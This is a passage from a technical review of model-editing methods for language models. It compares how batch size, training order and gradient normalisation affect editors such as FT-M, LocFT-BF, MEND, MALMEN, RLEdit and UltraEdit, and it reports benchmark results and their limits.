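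Corrections waiting for the next update can also go in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested IKE, which does this, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 10,000 CounterFact facts. It succeeded on every edit and on 51.2% of rewordings, but it took 1.28 seconds per edit at inference, compared with 0.32 for batch-equivalent AlphaEdit. That is slow for thousands of facts, but a queue of 20 or 100 would need IKE only until the next update.

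## Batch size in fine-tuning and learned editors

MEMIT and related methods find a target for each fact and then compute the new weights with a formula. Other editors use the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to lower the error on a new fact. Some follow it step by step, as in ordinary training, while others convert it into a single update. Batch size affects these editors differently, and in one case larger batches make editing worse, although they help MEMIT.

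### A fine-tuning editor that works best one fact at a time

FT-M fine-tunes a small part of the model by taking repeated gradient steps to lower the loss on the new answer (the negative log of its probability). Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B in the QAEdit experiment, where MEMIT did best with all 1,000 corrections in one update. They edited up to 80 facts at a time with FT-M, the most that fit in 80 GB of GPU memory. FT-M did best with one fact at a time and got drastically worse as the batches grew.

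MEMIT and FT-M appear to combine facts differently. MEMIT estimates a change for each fact before combining the changes, while FT-M minimises one loss for the whole batch. The average loss can be low even when the model hasn't learned one of the facts. For example, if 79 of 80 new answers have a probability of 0.99 and the last has 0.01, the average loss is only 0.07, although the loss on the failed fact is 4.6.

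They offer this only as a possible explanation, and the amount of training could be another. If FT-M takes 25 steps per batch, for example, editing 1,000 facts one at a time takes 25,000 steps, but editing them in 13 batches of up to 80 takes only 325. Training the larger batches for longer would show which explanation is right.

Even the best setting, FT-M with single facts, did badly. It passed the usual editing test on 92.5% of the corrections, but only 22.9% of the model's freely written answers were acceptable. On unrelated questions, the free-writing score was 0.4%.

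### The order of training

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that the main fault of fine-tuning editors is the order of training. These editors usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on and never return to it, which the paper calls *depth-first* training. Ordinary fine-tuning is *breadth-first* and passes over the whole dataset several times in small batches.

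The first experiment kept the batch size at one and changed only the order, to separate the effects of the two. These results are for FT-M and AdaLoRA, which trains small added matrices, on ZsRE. General ability is an average over five benchmarks, including MMLU and school mathematics.

| Model and editor | Success, depth-first → breadth-first | General ability, depth-first → breadth-first | General ability, unedited |
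|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 44.8 → 49.9 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B, FT-M | 41.1 → 100.0 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AdaLoRA | 2.5 → 88.5 | 25.4 → 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FT-M | 58.7 → 99.8 | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AdaLoRA | 3.4 → 90.6 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 58.5 |

With breadth-first training, nearly all the edits succeeded, but general ability improved less consistently and sometimes fell. Two other fine-tuning editors had success rates close to zero in either order. Yang and colleagues think these editors failed because one trains only on the last token of the answer and the other changes too few parameters.

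A second test showed the forgetting directly. It fine-tuned Llama-3 with FT-M on 1,000 facts split into five groups of 200. After depth-first training, success rose steadily from 51% on the oldest group to 96% on the newest. After five breadth-first passes, success was between 97% and 99% on every group.

They then increased the batch size while keeping the breadth-first order. Larger batches greatly improved the general ability of models edited with FT-M, but slightly reduced success on rewordings. They attribute the improvement to steadier gradients, since a step based on one fact can push the weights in an unusual direction.

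Larger batches hurt FT-M's edits when it trains on each batch once, but can help preserve the model's general ability when it returns to every fact. The breadth-first experiments did not test depth-first training with larger batches, the combination that failed on QAEdit.

The scores in the two papers are not comparable because the editors in the later work also train the model to stop after the answer. Many failures in the QAEdit study came from models that gave the right answer and then kept writing.

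In breadth-first training, "batch size" means the number of facts in one gradient step, and writing the whole list takes thousands of steps. For MEMIT, it means the number of facts edited jointly. By that definition, breadth-first training on 1,000 facts is one edit with a batch size of 1,000, even if each step uses only one fact.

### Whether repeated passes are still sequential editing

Yang and colleagues built the editor LocFT-BF on this recipe. They tried 160 places to edit in Llama-3-8B and chose one matrix in layer 22. Edits succeeded in nearly every place, so they chose mainly by how well the model kept its general abilities.

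With 3,000 ZsRE facts on this model, LocFT-BF succeeded on 99.0% of the edits, compared with 64.5% for AlphaEdit and 26.2% for MEMIT. The model's general ability score after editing with LocFT-BF was 57.0, almost the same as before. On CounterFact, LocFT-BF did worse than MEMIT on rewordings, scoring 33.2% to MEMIT's 48.5%. In the largest test, LocFT-BF wrote 100,000 ZsRE facts into Qwen2.5-72B. It succeeded on 99.8% of the edits and 57.6% of the rewordings, and general ability fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

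The paper calls these sequential edits, but repeated passes need all the facts from the start. The results therefore show how many facts one joint training run can write, not what happens when facts arrive over time and the editor no longer has the earlier ones.

For facts that do arrive over time, Yang and colleagues propose keeping the full list and fine-tuning again on everything, either after each new fact or after a small batch. This would avoid most forgetting, because the old facts stay in the training data. The cost depends heavily on how often the editor runs. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per fact in the 3,000-fact test. If that rate holds and every run covers the full list so far, reaching 3,000 facts would take:

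| New facts before each run | Runs | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 14 days |
| 100 | 30 | 3.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 | 14 minutes |

Retraining after every fact is therefore wasteful, but a nightly run is practical. At 20 corrections a day, the list would hold 7,300 facts after a year, and a run would take about 33 minutes. If each run starts from the original model, the user can also replace an outdated correction by deleting it from the list.

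In this form, the method resembles the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, since both are meant to give the same result as a joint edit on all the facts so far. But MEMIT can update running sums, while fine-tuning has to repeat the training.

### Networks that turn gradients into updates

MEND (2022) avoids a long optimisation for each edit by training a second network to produce the update. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains the factorisation that makes this computationally practical. For one token, the gradient for a weight matrix W is a column times a row, ghᵀ, where h is the input vector to W and g is the gradient with respect to its output vector.

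In Llama-3-8B, the matrix that MEMIT edits has about 59 million entries, but the vectors g and h together have 18,432. MEND's network takes these two vectors and returns two new ones, whose product is the update. Its training rewards successful edits and penalises changes to the model's answers on unrelated inputs.

The network learns from one fixed model, but every edit changes that model. Li and colleagues say that editors of this kind tend to fail after about 100 edits. Yang and colleagues tested MEND on two models using QAEdit. It scored zero on both after 1,000 single edits, and batches of up to 16 facts didn't help.

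MALMEN (2024) improves how such an editor combines many facts. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *UltraEdit* that separate updates can cancel or reinforce one another when added together. MALMEN instead takes the change v that each proposed update would make to the output for its own input h, and uses least squares to find one matrix that fits all these changes. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the solution in *More Edits, More Stable*. It is MEMIT's formula with the identity matrix in place of C₀. The identity matrix keeps the update small but does not specially protect the directions that ordinary text uses.

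Suppose the two facts with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier worked example need output changes of 1 and −1, respectively. Adding two separate updates gives (0.4, −0.8), which changes the outputs by only 0.4 and −0.4. Least squares with a very small λ produces both requested changes almost exactly, as EMMET did.

MALMEN solves a problem within a batch, but later batches can still damage the edits made in earlier ones. Gu and colleagues used it to write 20,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 at a time. Its success rate was 94.5% on FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify, but 0.2% on ZsRE.

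### Training the network on whole sequences

RLEdit, by Li and colleagues, addresses the mismatch between the fixed network and the changing model. During training, the network edits a model many times in a row, so it also learns from gradients of models that already contain edits. After each edit, the training procedure measures four things:

- the loss on the new fact
- the change in the model's answers to unrelated questions, compared with the original model
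- the same two losses for the last few facts, with less weight on older ones
- the size of the update

It adds these up over the whole sequence before adjusting the network, so training penalizes updates that write the current fact well but ruin the previous ones.

Li and colleagues train the network by backpropagating the total loss, so the procedure is close to ordinary training on long sequences, although they describe it as reinforcement learning. In their description, the network is the agent, the language model is its environment, and the reward is the negative of the total loss.

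The RLEdit paper reports satisfactory performance after more than 20,000 edits, at 0.17 seconds each. Gu and colleagues tested RLEdit on 20,000 facts in batches of 100, and its results varied widely. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it succeeded on 84.7% of ZsRE edits but on none of the FEVER edits. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored above 90% on both. RLEdit needs training data, and Gu and colleagues gave it as many training examples as edits.

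### UltraEdit and its running statistics

UltraEdit has no network to train and no targets to search for. Gu and colleagues write 100 facts per update. For each matrix it edits, UltraEdit does the following:

1. It runs the model forwards and backwards on every fact and records h and g at the position of the answer.
2. It updates a running mean and standard deviation for each component of h and g.
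3. It subtracts the mean from each component and divides by the standard deviation, which gives normalised vectors h̃ and g̃.
4. It sets the requested change in output to v = −η‖h̃‖²g̃, where η is a small constant.
5. It combines the 100 requests with the same least-squares formula as MALMEN, using the original h and λ = 1.

The running mean m covers every fact so far. If the editor has seen N facts and the next n have an average of z̄, the mean becomes

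$$m + \frac{n}{N+n}\left(\bar z - m\right)$$

The 200th batch of 100 therefore moves the mean by only 1/200 of the difference.

Ma and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per edit for UltraEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 6.02 seconds for AlphaEdit. At UltraEdit's speed, 2 million edits would take about 39 hours.

By the classification used for MEMIT, UltraEdit is nearly history-agnostic, because its update formula contains neither C₀ nor the inputs of earlier edits. Only the running statistics carry information from one batch to the next. Yet it still works after thousands of updates, while history-agnostic versions of MEMIT fail within a few hundred.

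Gu and colleagues argue that the normalisation serves the same purpose as C₀, which may give some intuition but doesn't show that their method is equivalent to MEMIT. If the normalisation makes the inputs equally variable and uncorrelated, C₀ becomes the identity matrix, and MEMIT's formula reduces to theirs. But dividing each component by its own standard deviation doesn't remove correlations between components, and the formula uses the inputs *before* normalisation.

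### What the test of two million edits measured

For the largest test, Gu and colleagues built UltraEditBench, a collection of about 2 million questions made from Wikidata, and wrote all of them in batches of 100. That is about 20,000 updates. They scored the edits only after the last update, so the results include any forgetting:

| Model | Edits, after 20,000 | Edits, after 2 million | Unrelated questions, unedited | Unrelated questions, after 2 million |
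|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 84.0 | 81.7 | 22.2 | 76.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.7 | 81.7 | 31.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 85.7 | 83.5 | 27.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79.0 | 80.7 | 26.4 | 76.0 |

Edit success barely changes between 20,000 and 2 million facts. Llama-3's score on unrelated questions rose from about 27 to 78, whereas an editor that left other knowledge alone would have kept it about the same. The edits may have taught the models the benchmark's style of answer, in which case this score is a poor measure of how well other knowledge was preserved.

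Gu and colleagues tested general ability only up to 20,000 edits, where UltraEdit left Llama-3 almost unchanged on four tasks. They acknowledge that they didn't evaluate it after 2 million. They also used a language model as a judge only on ZsRE, again with 20,000 edits:

| Model | Success, usual rule | Success, language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.3 | 24.5 |
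| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.0 | 32.7 |

On Llama-3, AlphaEdit scored 58.5% under the judge, higher than UltraEdit, although it was well behind UltraEdit under the usual rule. The success rates after 2 million edits could therefore be much lower when the model writes its answers freely.

In later tests, Yang and colleagues found that general ability declined sharply with both UltraEdit and RLEdit beyond 20,000 edits, while Ma and colleagues found it largely stable up to 30,000. These findings can both be right, because Yang and colleagues tested no sizes between 20,000 and 50,000. Their benchmarks also included translation and mathematics, while Ma and colleagues used only language-understanding tasks. There is little reason to assume that a model keeps its general ability through 2 million edits.

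### Why normalisation could stabilise a long series

Ma and colleagues (2026) explain the stability by splitting each gradient g into an average shared by all the edits and a part specific to the fact. If every update includes the shared part, the weights keep moving in the same direction. Subtracting the running mean removes most of the shared part. What remains differs from fact to fact, so updates for unrelated facts should be almost at right angles.

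The difference matters more as the series gets longer. For example, 200 updates of length 1 move the weights by 200 if they all point in the same direction, but by only √200, or about 14, if they are at right angles to one another.

Their theory describes a loop in which more edits improve the estimates of the mean and spread, better estimates keep the updates bounded and less likely to interfere, and small updates keep the gradients from changing much before the next batch. Early edits should therefore help later ones. In a test with 20,000 edits, the second half succeeded more often when the editor had already written the first half. MEMIT showed the opposite pattern in the QAEdit experiment, where each new batch tended to start with a lower score.

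Direct measurements also support the account. On GPT-J, successive UltraEdit updates were nearly at right angles to each other, but with normalisation removed they were not. On Llama-3, UltraEdit's updates stayed bounded in size, while AlphaEdit's grew steadily.

The theory doesn't guarantee that a series can continue forever. A bound on each update still lets the total change grow, though only in proportion to the square root of the number of updates. The proofs also assume that changes in the true mean and spread of the gradients shrink faster than 1/t after t updates. Ma and colleagues can't observe these directly, so they checked that the running estimates stabilize. But a running average stabilizes almost automatically, because each batch has less influence than the one before.

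Some of the ablation evidence is weaker than it looks. When Gu and colleagues removed normalisation, average success on 20,000 ZsRE edits fell from 84.5% to 36.15%, the same average as the three unedited models. Ma and colleagues got 39.13% without normalisation on Mistral-7B, and the unedited model scored 39.14%. Without normalisation, the editor barely changed the models, probably because η was far too small for the raw gradients. A fair comparison would retune η.

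A better test kept the normalisation but stopped updating the statistics. Success fell to 1.1%, far below that of the unedited models, so the outdated statistics were harmful.

Ma and colleagues use their analysis to improve UltraEdit. Their version, StableEdit, first writes a few warm-up edits to get reliable statistics and also removes correlations between components of the gradient. After 500,000 edits to Llama-3 from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata, the success rate was 72.4% with StableEdit and 69.0% with UltraEdit. The warm-up edits don't need to resemble the later ones. Replacing them with medical facts changed the scores by an average of only 0.43 points.

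The main comparisons of UltraEdit and StableEdit all use 100 facts per update, so they don't show how batch size affects either editor. According to its formulas, UltraEdit doesn't write the first fact in a series of single edits, because the running mean equals that fact's own values and the normalised vectors are therefore zero. For the second fact, every component becomes about 0.71 or −0.71, whatever its original size. A batch of 100 avoids both problems. Someone who wants to apply corrections one by one can avoid them with a warm-up, which collects the normalisation statistics from other facts first.
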